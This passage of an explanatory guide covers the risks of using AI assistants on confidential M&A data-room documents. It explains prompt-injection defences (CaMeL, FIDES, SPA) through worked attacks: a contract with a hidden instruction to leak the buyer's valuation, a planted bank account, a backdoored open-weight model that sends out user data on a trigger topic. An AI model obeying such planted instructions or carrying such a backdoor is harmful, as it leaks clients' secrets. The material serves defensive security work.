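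The lawyer could also keep all five tools in one session and approve each question before the software posts it. This is reasonable for three questions a day but not for a hundred. Meta says that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Separating planning from reading

Dividing the tools between sessions leaves the lawyer to carry information from one to the other. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design that can read and act within one task. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stands between them. If the lawyer asks for a summary of a customer's letter, the work goes like this:

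1. The privileged model reads her request and asks the controller to open the letter.
2. The controller stores the text under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, and the controller passes the letter to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it to the lawyer when the privileged model asks it to.

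An instruction in the letter can therefore change the summary but can't reach the model that holds the tools. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before showing it to the privileged model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes software harder to build and because any mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

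Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the design, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

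DeepMind's answer was CaMeL. Its privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". To protect Bob's document, the policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user.

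These policies provide most of the protection against attacks on data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran on the model MiMo-v2.5 with the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

### One request through CaMeL

Suppose the lawyer asks: "Compare the Northgate contract with our draft report, and ask the seller for any annex we still need." The contract contains a hidden instruction to include the buyer's valuation in the next question. The privileged model has not seen the contract, and writes this plan:

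```
contract = open_document("Northgate contract")
draft    = read_draft("Draft report")
question = quarantined_model("Ask for any annex still needed",
                             contract, draft)
post_question(question)
```

The interpreter runs the first two lines and tags the results. At the third line, the quarantined model reads both texts. In the worst case, it follows the hidden instruction and writes the valuation into the question. The interpreter can't detect this because it computes the new value's tags from the tags of the two input values, not from what the text means.

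| Value | Came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| contract | Seller | Seller, clean team |
| draft | Clean team | Clean team |
| question | Seller and clean team | Clean team |

Only someone who may read both the contract and the draft may read the question:

{seller, clean team} ∩ {clean team} = {clean team}

At the fourth line, the policy for posting requires the recipient to be among the permitted readers. The recipient is the seller, so the interpreter blocks the call. The check doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, but as a result it would also have blocked the call if the quarantined model had ignored the hidden instruction and written an innocent question.

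The interpreter can show the lawyer the question for approval, and she would probably notice a valuation written out in full, though perhaps not one disguised as a reference number. Changing the request would be safer. If she asks only for annexes that the contract mentions and the room lacks, the plan doesn't need to open the draft. Both the seller and the clean team are then allowed to read the question, and the interpreter posts it. The hidden instruction can still make the question strange, but the quarantined model has never seen the valuation.

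### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL writes its plan before it has read anything. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, lets the agent choose its next step as it goes. Information-flow control means labelling data and letting software decide from the labels where the data may go. In FIDES, each piece of data has a trust label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When a model or tool makes *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

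trust(*z*) = trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The agent's input also has labels, which cover everything the planning model has seen. If a tool returns data that would make these labels stricter, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name, as in the dual-model pattern. The agent can pass the variable to another tool unread or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also read the contents itself, but its input then takes on the stricter labels. An agent that reads one of the seller's contracts itself becomes untrusted for the rest of the session.

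Before each tool call, FIDES can check two policies. The trusted-action policy allows a call with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow policy allows data to go only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that send data, later Microsoft systems accept a call that satisfies either policy, on the reasoning that if no attacker influenced the call, the user must have intended it. A clean team should require every such call to satisfy the permitted-flow policy, because the model might copy the valuation into a question by mistake, and with no attacker involved, that call would satisfy the trusted-action policy.

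FIDES also has a compromise for tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents. It can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no to a question such as "Does this contract let the customer cancel?" The answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, which is too little for an instruction. An operator can decide to let the agent act on such answers. The bits add up, though, so an agent that asks the same question about a thousand contracts gives the people who wrote them a thousand small influences on what it does.

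### Carrying labels into later requests

Stored results can carry an attack from one request to a later one, but an assistant that forgot everything after each request would be tiresome to use on a deal that lasts for weeks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker planted. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice, and by then nothing marks the account number as untrusted.

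SPA, released in August 2026, keeps the labels with the stored data. For each new request, the planning model receives only a description of the stored data, such as "payment details from an invoice", not the contents. It writes a complete plan, and before any tool runs, a checker calculates the labels that every value would have. The bank account still has Monday's "untrusted" label, so the checker rejects a plan that would pay money into it. SPA then stops without letting the model revise the plan, because an attacker could use repeated revisions to find a version that passes.

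The checker also tracks influence that doesn't involve copying. If a plan posts a question only when a contract contains a certain clause, the contract has influenced the posting, even if the question contains none of its words. SPA therefore applies the contract's labels to every step inside that condition.

In the data room, a system like this could let the lawyer use Monday's research in her questions on Tuesday while keeping track of which facts came from the seller.

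### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. In the table, the results in brackets are for the same models without the protection. The CaMeL results come from *CapLite*, in which Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 openly available models.

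| System | Successful attacks | Completed tasks, no attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, 15 open models | 0.14% (16.7%) | 24.9% (59.4%) | Xu and colleagues |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 0 attacks (152 attacks) | 41–59% by task area (70–99%) | Costa and colleagues |
| SPA, single requests | 0.0% (0.4%) | 29.0% (53.0%) | Girrens and Wang |
| SPA, linked requests | 0.2% (0.3%) | 35.3% (62.5%) | Girrens and Wang |

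The rows are not a ranking, because the models and attacks differ. For SPA, the figures in brackets are for the same planner without label checks. That planner already blocked nearly every attack, so adding the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half for a security gain too small to see in this test. Girrens and Wang point out that the test barely covers delayed attacks like the one with the invoice, so it can't show how much the labels would help against those.

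CaMeL's attack rate is low partly because the agent did not always do the work. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, and on one of them CaMeL ended up without a working program in 68% of runs. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different model, MiniMax-M2.7. In 5,581 test cases, CaMeL stopped the attack but also failed the user's task, and in 4,706 of these the agent made at most two tool calls.

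Better models reduce the loss. Without policy checks, FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both ran on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o. The most recent evidence is *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the FIDES approach to agents that use a web browser and tested it with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To make the test as hard as possible, the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. With two of the models, SPIDES completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because hiding sensitive attachments from the main model avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters.

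SPIDES needed the user to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task. The researchers assumed that the user always tells safe requests from dangerous ones, but real users sometimes get this wrong.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons with an unprotected agent are unfair to these systems, because in serious work an unprotected agent has to ask a person before every consequential action. On the model o3-mini, an agent under that rule could complete 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% because it has access to the policies and plans its actions around them.

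Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a document once, instead of approving each action based on it. For a to-do list with ten items, that means one decision instead of ten. This shortcut needs care in a data room, because the lawyer could unknowingly vouch for hidden text.

CaMeL takes more time and computing than an unprotected agent. In *ToolFence* (2026), it averaged 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, against 6.31 seconds for the unprotected agent, mainly because it calls the model repeatedly to write and run its program. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task against 28,000, partly because programs failed and needed repeated repairs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task on GPT-4o took 2.8 times as many input tokens as without a defence.

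FIDES can use far more tokens, because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both systems to agents that control a computer. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. SPA plans only once per request, so its token use should be closer to CaMeL's.

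For the buyer's assistant, a research session that can't post anything provides most of the benefit with almost no drawbacks. CaMeL or FIDES becomes worth adopting when the agent must act on what it has read so many times a day that a person can't check each action properly.

### Where these designs fall short

All of these systems enforce whatever policies and labels the operator gives them, including wrong ones. Zverev and colleagues note that an incorrect label either leaves data unprotected or blocks legitimate work. A data room has an advantage over the open web because its index already records who uploaded each file and which parties may open it, and software can turn these records into labels. But if someone has put a price list in the wrong folder, the assistant will apply the wrong label to every value taken from the list.

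An operator also has to check that a system's guarantee covers the secret in question. CapLite, which Xu and colleagues propose as a cheaper alternative to CaMeL, allowed none of 13,935 attacks and used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent. It lets the agent send something only if the user's request states the recipient, and applies the same rule to amounts and destinations. This protects well against an outsider who wants the valuation sent to a new address, but it does not restrict the text of a message. In the data room, the likely attacker is the seller, which is already the proper recipient of every question, so the agent could still reveal the valuation in the text of a question.

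Policies are easiest to write for tools that do one thing. Posting a question always sends text to the seller, whereas a click in a browser may follow a link or delete an account. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that use a computer's command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though the paper limits this result to its own adaptation. The result is still a reason to give the assistant five narrow tools instead of one general-purpose tool.

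CaMeL also checks each call as it comes up, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the order of events, such as "counsel must approve the report before anyone outside the clean team receives it". If the plan leaves out the approval, the agent may read hundreds of contracts before the interpreter blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan against such rules before running it and returns a failing plan to the model for repair.

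These designs are poorly suited to open-ended work. CaMeL works well for the lawyer's original question, about which customers can cancel and what they pay, because the steps are the same whatever the contracts say. It works badly for a request to "look through the contracts and follow up anything unusual", because each step depends on what the agent has just read. The extreme case is an AgentDojo task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and do what it says. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL without policy checks handled such a task by writing a program that carried out every instruction in the file, including the attacker's. Costa and colleagues count many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks as intended, because those tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a document.

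An agent's choices can also leak information. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls the direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. For example, if a seller can see in the data room's access log that the assistant opened every document about one lawsuit, the seller learns what worries the buyer, even though the assistant sent nothing.

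The policies also don't protect the lawyer from a false answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail with an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. In the data room, a planted sentence could make the model report that Northgate has no right to cancel. The system would still follow the lawyer's plan and make only allowed tool calls, but the report would be wrong, and the buyer might pay too much for the company.

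When the quarantined model reads each contract in a separate call, a planted sentence can falsify only the answer about the contract it appears in. The report should quote the clause behind each answer so that the lawyer can check the answers that matter most to the price. When the answer is that a contract has no such clause, there is nothing to quote, and she has to check the contract herself.

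## Choosing where the model runs and what records are kept

Even if a research session cannot post anything to the seller, it still sends contract text to the computer that runs the model, and another company may own that computer.

The buyer has four main options. It can call an outside service, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It can use a supplier's model through its own account with a cloud company. It can download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced) and run it on machines cut off from the internet. Or it can run a model on a machine whose processor encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner cannot easily read it.

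| | Who can see the prompts | Stored copies | Lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside service | The supplier's automated checks, and sometimes its staff | Often 30 days of prompts and answers; saved files and conversations for longer | Little, though strict retention terms rule out some features |
| Supplier's model in a cloud account | The cloud company's automated checks, and sometimes its staff | From nothing to 30 days, depending on the model | Sometimes the newest models |
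| Open-weight model on isolated machines | Whoever runs the machines | Whatever they choose to log | The strongest models and all online tools |
| Model in protected memory | The software inside, and whoever controls that software | Whatever that software writes out | Models whose owners won't load them there |

### The copies one question creates

The model has no memory of earlier calls, so the application normally resends the whole input at each step of answering the lawyer's question about who can cancel. It therefore sends the passages from her first search at least four times, and a supplier that logs prompts may store each copy.

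OpenAI publishes a detailed list of what its developer service keeps. The table shows OpenAI's default retention periods and also includes the trace, a copy the buyer makes itself that records everything an agent did.

| Copy | Contents | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Stored exchange | Prompt, retrieved passages and answer | At least 30 days on the Responses interface |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, answers and automated ratings of them | Up to 30 days |
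| Prompt cache | Intermediate calculations from reading the prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files | Whole documents | Until the customer deletes them |
| Hosted search index | Embeddings (the passages' vectors) and usually the passages | Until the customer deletes it, then 30 days |
| Saved conversation | Questions, answers and tool results | Until the customer deletes it |
| Outside tool server | Whatever the tool call contained | The server's operator decides |
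| Trace | Every model call, tool call and result | The buyer decides |

Developers keep traces to find out why an agent gave a wrong answer, and security staff use them to detect misuse. A full trace of the lawyer's request would put contracts, customer prices and the draft report in one file. If the buyer's whole IT department can open that file, the restrictions on the 60 clean-team documents do little to keep their contents confidential. Each trace needs the same access rules as the most sensitive document in it.

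An assistant built into the data room leaves other records. Ansarada's *AI that cannot leave the room*, a vendor's description of its own product, says that prompts and answers disappear once a request is complete. The room's storage keeps translations, lists of names and the text the software extracts from scanned pages, and a separate audit trail records each user's views and searches. Baker Donelson's *The Deal Team's New Colleague*, a law firm's guide from August 2026, says some data rooms now use such records to show sellers, in real time, which documents hold a buyer's attention. The buyer should ask whether those reports include the assistant's searches.

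### Why a promise not to train is not enough

Suppliers' sales pages usually begin with a promise not to train on customers' data. Training changes a model's weights, so the promise means no future model will learn a competitor's price list from that data and repeat it to someone else. The supplier may still store the data. For example, OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer service since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it logs prompts for up to 30 days.

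While a stored copy exists, a reviewer may read it, an intruder may steal it and a court may demand it. Euronext, which sells the Admincontrol data room, reports that in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order exempted business customers with zero-retention terms. Suppliers may also keep suspicious content for longer than their standard period. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* allowed two years for chats that its safety software had flagged and seven years for the scores the software gave them.

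Under "zero data retention", the supplier agrees not to store prompts and answers after it has processed a request. The customer usually has to apply for it, and it covers only some features. OpenAI's version doesn't cover hosted conversations, search indexes or agents, so a customer that wants an agent with zero retention has to run those parts itself. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero retention doesn't cover the company's managed agents, whose session transcripts remain until the customer deletes them.

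A data room vendor can have zero-retention terms with its model host and still keep its own copies. Euronext, for example, has an exemption from its cloud provider's abuse monitoring, but its AI system stores queued requests, model outputs and a temporary cache in a separate database. The buyer needs to know what each company in the chain keeps.

### Outside services

An outside service is the easiest way for the buyer to get a supplier's newest models. In 2026 those models came with new retention rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six versions of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for which the company requires at least 30 days of retention on every platform, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open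 one if, for example, the safety software flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many companies in regulated industries could not accept this. In September 2026 Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring records in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software still analyses the records, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models until the system is ready.

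OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a similar approach. Automated checks would look across related requests, using content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI would receive only the type and severity of any problem.

In both designs, the supplier no longer holds the stored text, but the text still exists. A clean team then has another archive of contract passages inside the buyer's company, and the buyer has to keep its sales staff out of it.

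### A supplier's model in the customer's cloud account

Large companies often use the same models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which already hold their data and have signed contracts about it. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer chooses a data retention setting, and each model has a minimum setting. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS refuses requests to a model that requires storage if the customer has set retention to "none". An administrator can impose "none" on the whole organisation, so that nobody on a deal team can switch storage on to get a better model.

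Claude Opus 4.8 works under that setting, but the Fable models do so only if AWS has approved the account for zero retention. Without that approval, AWS keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of the temporary zero-retention arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1, so a sale that begins that month could easily continue past it.

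These terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 arrived on AWS in June 2026, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, with human review. Until then, no supplier had seen the data of AWS customers, and many companies had approved the service for that reason. Health organisations also had an agreement with AWS to protect patient data, which might not cover Anthropic. AWS no longer shares the data, but a company that approved the service in May and didn't check again would have missed both changes.

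When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, it does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft may store a sample of suspicious prompts for its own employees to review, unless it has approved the customer for an exemption. An exempt customer can confirm that storage is off by checking that the ContentLogging setting is "false".

Google and Anthropic have published conflicting accounts of where data goes when the model runs on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says customers must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's guidance says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. A buyer should have its contract state whether the data leaves Google's cloud.

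The cloud company's name also doesn't show who handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude on Microsoft's cloud and for one of the two versions on Google's. Anthropic is also the processor for one of the two versions on AWS, so two assistants that both "run Claude on AWS" may send the price table to different companies.

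Several parties share a data clean room, but "the customer's account" belongs to only one of them. If a newspaper and a grocery store analyse their sales through a model in the newspaper's account, the newspaper's administrators may be able to read prompts that quote the store's records. The clean room's operator should hold the account, or the two companies should agree in advance who can open its logs.

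### Open-weight models on isolated machines

Many research agreements rule out both of these arrangements. Trusted research environments restrict internet access, and even licences that let researchers keep records on their own computers often forbid sending individual records to an outside service. An open-weight model can run beside the data, but only if the environment's rules allow it.

UK practice is unsettled. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a trusted research environment for data from long-running population studies. In December 2025, its rules let researchers request permission to import a model if they named it, linked to its source and explained how they would use it (UK LLC, 2025). By 21 May 2026, the rules barred researchers from importing any pre-trained or partly trained model, its weights or related training materials (UK LLC, 2026). Both versions forbid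 taking a model out because its weights may contain details about participants.

Researchers can still use AI methods inside the environment if they have scientific and ethical approval. UK LLC calls its position cautious and cites public concern about security, disclosure and biased results. It expects to relax the import rule as it learns more about the risks.

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), a team based at University College London, argue for running models locally in *Agentic coding without the cloud*. They built a benchmark, RRBench, from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already turned the study's raw survey files into a clean dataset. RRBench divides that work into 20 tasks, which together produce 102 variables, such as ethnicity, body mass index and household income.

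For each task, an agent received the raw files, descriptions of their contents and detailed instructions. It wrote a program in the statistical language R, ran it and corrected its mistakes without human help. Software then compared the agent's dataset with the researchers' version cell by cell. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while numerical variables had to match almost exactly. The team ran every task three times on each of eight models, all small enough for a laptop or a powerful desktop computer.

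| Model | Average share of a task's variables correct | Tasks with every variable correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.4% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 62.0% | 38.3% |

The team's headline figure of 87.9% is from the first column, where a task with nine of ten variables correct scores 90%, rather than the zero it gets in the second. The second column is more relevant to a researcher who needs the whole dataset, and it shows that even the best model got something wrong in a quarter of the tasks. No model ever completed the housing tenure task, whose categories are specific to the survey. The smallest model, Gemma 4 E4B, produced nothing usable because it could not write its tool calls in the required format.

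Only some of these errors change the findings. Much of the disagreement came from how the programs coded missing answers. When the team left those cells out, 94.4% of the variables Gemma 4 31B produced were correct, and its data gave the same results as the researchers' data in all six test regressions.

Ministral 3 14B made what the team calls silent errors. Its programs ran without warnings and its tables looked normal, but it had coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so later calculations treated them as real incomes. In the correct data, people in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at age 32 than people who weren't, but in Ministral's data their incomes were £10.60 higher. Only the comparison with the researchers' dataset revealed the mistake, and a new project would have no such dataset. A researcher therefore has to read the program as well as the results.

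RRBench tests data preparation under detailed instructions. With brief instructions, only about 63% of the variables the best-performing model produced were correct. The scores also don't show how well a local model would read 4,000 contracts or resist instructions hidden in them. Larger open-weight models exist, but the most powerful need computers that most researchers don't have, as the team points out in a guest article for DARE UK. The operator of a research environment could buy one such computer for all its users to share.

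The team makes a similar recommendation, that operators offer local models inside their environments. One team member, Andy Boyd, works at UK LLC. The recommendation is compatible with UK LLC's ban, which stops researchers from bringing in their own models but still allows UK LLC to install one it has chosen and tested.

### Models that arrive already tampered with

Choosing the model centrally also matters because isolation doesn't make a model trustworthy. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model and publish it as a specialist version for medicine or law. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) showed that such a model can behave normally until a conversation turns to a chosen subject, then use its tools to send stored information about the user to an attacker.

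A tampered model from an untrusted source can steal private data if it has access to the data and an outgoing connection. Running the model on a machine with no outgoing connection prevents this form of theft, but the model could still falsify an analysis or hide records in a results file that a researcher later takes out.

An operator should download the weights from the original developer and compare the file's hash with the one the developer published. A match proves that nobody altered the file in transit, but not that the developer trained the model honestly, so it proves very little about a specialist version from an unknown publisher.

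### Protected memory and remote attestation

Confidential computing offers a way to use rented machines without trusting everyone who administers them. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others, so the cloud company's own software cannot read it. But the buyer also needs evidence that the distant machine really has this protection and runs the promised program. Remote attestation provides it:

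1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software that it loads, called a measurement.
2. The buyer's computer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs a report with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The buyer's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. If both are right, it encrypts the documents with a public key from the report, and only the protected software can decrypt them.

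In symbols, the report is

*R* = Sign(*k*; H(software), *n*, *p*)

where *k* is the chip's secret key, H the hash function, *n* the random number and *p* the public key.

The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that writes every prompt to a log can pass the check, and so can an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a contract. Somebody has to inspect the program first and record its measurement.

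The protection also has to cover the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's calculations. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that ordinary protected virtual machines leave GPU memory exposed. Their system, Omega, combines protected AMD processors with Nvidia's H100 GPU and includes the model and tools in what it attests. Each protected machine takes about 18 seconds to start, so Omega runs many agents inside one machine and keeps them apart. In the researchers' tests, it matched the performance of unprotected systems.

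Omega does not defend against someone with physical access to the hardware. Two 2025 projects, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used such access to insert cheap home-made circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail targeted current servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The memory encryption it attacked always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value, and TEE.fail used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports. With one of these signing keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

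The attacker has to open the server, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Protected memory therefore still helps against hackers and administrators who work remotely. It is a reasonable choice in a large cloud company's guarded data centre, but it gives much weaker protection if the seller hosts the data room in its own building and the buyer wants to keep its valuation from the seller.

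### Confidentiality agreements and the duty to destroy

Before entering a data room, a bidder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits who may receive the documents and what they may do with them. Most NDAs predate generative AI. *Responsibly Using AI in M&A* (2026), on the DealLawyers.com blog, reports Baker Donelson's warning that entering data room documents into an outside AI tool may breach the NDA by disclosing them to a third party. Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* adds that NDAs normally allow disclosure to employees and authorised representatives, and an AI provider is neither. Most NDAs also don't specify whether software counts as a recipient.

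The strictest new NDA clauses forbid users to enter confidential information into any generative AI system. Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025) offers one, along with milder alternatives. Carta's *AI clauses in NDAs* advises against a total ban and recommends allowing secure business tools while forbidding training. Carta sells AI-based legal services, but its advice against a total ban is reasonable because data rooms themselves now use AI to sort and redact documents, so a bidder could hardly comply. Carta's version also needs a limit on retention. A seller that wants no AI used on its documents can ask some vendors, including Ansarada, to switch it off for the whole room.

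Most NDAs also require the buyer to return or destroy everything when talks end, and often to certify that it has done so. Suppose the sale collapses on 1 March and the buyer has ten days to comply. The lawyer's last prompt, from 28 February, may stay in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log until 30 March. If the buyer deletes its hosted search index on 5 March, OpenAI removes the index from its servers on 4 April. A certificate signed on 11 March would therefore be false, even though the buyer had deleted everything it could.

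Whether those leftovers breach the agreement depends on its definitions. Terms.Law's strictest version defines confidential information to include embeddings, model weights, logs and outputs, so the duty to destroy would cover the assistant's draft report. The most permissive version covers only the original documents, which would let a losing bidder keep a searchable index of a competitor's contracts.

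KJK's *AI and M&A NDAs* (2026) advises buyers to find out, before uploading anything, whether the AI provider retains data, and advises sellers to make sure the data can technically be destroyed. In practice, the buyer should have zero retention in place before the first upload and keep the search index and traces on its own systems. If a supplier must keep logs for 30 days, the NDA can allow them to expire on that schedule and require them to stay confidential until then.

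A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, even if its NDA requires their deletion. Mayer Brown (2026) warns deal teams that the other side may obtain their prompts and AI outputs in litigation, and suggests mentioning these materials explicitly in contracts. The longer version in Mondaq, *M&A Discovery in the AI Era*, also includes conversation logs and chat histories. The agreement should therefore specify who may hold such records during a dispute, and the clean team's outside counsel is the obvious choice.

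## Limiting what the AI system can retrieve

The model can't reveal the competitor's prices unless they reach its input. The surest way to keep them from the buyer's sales manager is therefore to prevent any search run on his behalf from returning passages from the 60 clean-team documents. The data room's permissions already stop him from opening those documents, but they may not apply to the search index, which holds copies of the text outside the protected folders.

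### From documents to passages

When the software cuts a contract into passages, it has to record with each passage which document it came from and which people or groups may open that document. When someone asks a question, the software looks up that person's groups and compares them with the record. Passages from the 60 documents are therefore available to the lawyer, who belongs to the clean team, but not to the sales manager, who doesn't.

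DataRobot's *Introducing ACL Hydration*, a supplier's announcement, says that most retrieval systems keep no record of who may see each passage. DataRobot keeps this information in access control lists (ACLs), which name the people and groups who may open a file. It stores the lists separately from the passages, so changing one folder's permissions doesn't require rewriting thousands of index entries. It also has to match identities, because a person may have different user names in the data room and the company directory.

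An assistant that copies existing file permissions also copies their mistakes. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office files, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that this is often far more than anyone intended, because companies share whole sites with everyone and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that he had seen many cases of agents revealing material to employees who should not have had access. His explanation is that companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and that effort doesn't deter an agent. This is convincing, although Zenity sells protection against the problem. The seller should therefore check the folder permissions before anyone connects an assistant.

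### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose all 4,000 documents share one index, and the sales manager asks which customers get discounts. If the software filters after the search, it finds the ten passages most similar to his question and then removes those he may not read. Suppose eight come from clean-team documents. The model then answers from the other two, perhaps a brochure and a general sales policy. Permitted passages that ranked just below the top ten might have answered his question, but the software never fetched them.

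If the screen displays "2 of 10 results shown", a user searching for discounts learns that there is hidden material about them. By comparing the counts for different customers' names, the user could guess which customers have special terms. Hiding the count helps only a little if the user knows that a search normally returns ten passages.

The software could fetch more passages to make up for those it will remove. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more with an "inflation factor":

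λ = ⌈passages in the index / passages in the index that the user may read⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. A user who is allowed to read a fifth of the index has λ = 5, so a search for ten passages has to fetch 50. But the formula assumes that forbidden passages are spread evenly across subjects. The sales manager can open 3,940 of the 4,000 documents. If the documents are all about the same length, λ is 4,000/3,940 rounded up, or 2, and the software fetches 20 passages. For a question about discounts, nearly all 20 could still come from the clean team's price agreements.

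Filtering before the search avoids the problem. The software selects the passages he may read and ranks only those, so he gets the ten best permitted passages and the results don't reveal how many others are hidden from him.

The main argument for filtering afterwards is speed. A large index links each passage to similar ones, and the search follows these links instead of comparing the question with every passage. Removing the forbidden passages can break the paths between the others. A separate index for each group of users avoids this but stores shared passages more than once. In an example with three groups, Han and colleagues found that separate indexes took 1.5 times the storage. Their own system copies some blocks of data and merges others to stay within a storage limit.

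A data room is usually too small for any of this to matter. If 4,000 documents produce 100,000 passages, each with a vector of 1,000 numbers, comparing a question with every passage takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce document permissions and calls filtering after the search "insufficient alone". Its own example combines all three, and the same combination would suit the data room:

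| Method | Main weakness | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search, using permissions stored with the passages | Fails if the stored permissions are wrong or out of date | Ordinary folders |
| Separate index | Duplicates shared documents | The 60 clean-team documents |
| Filter after the search | The index has already released the forbidden passages | As a second check |

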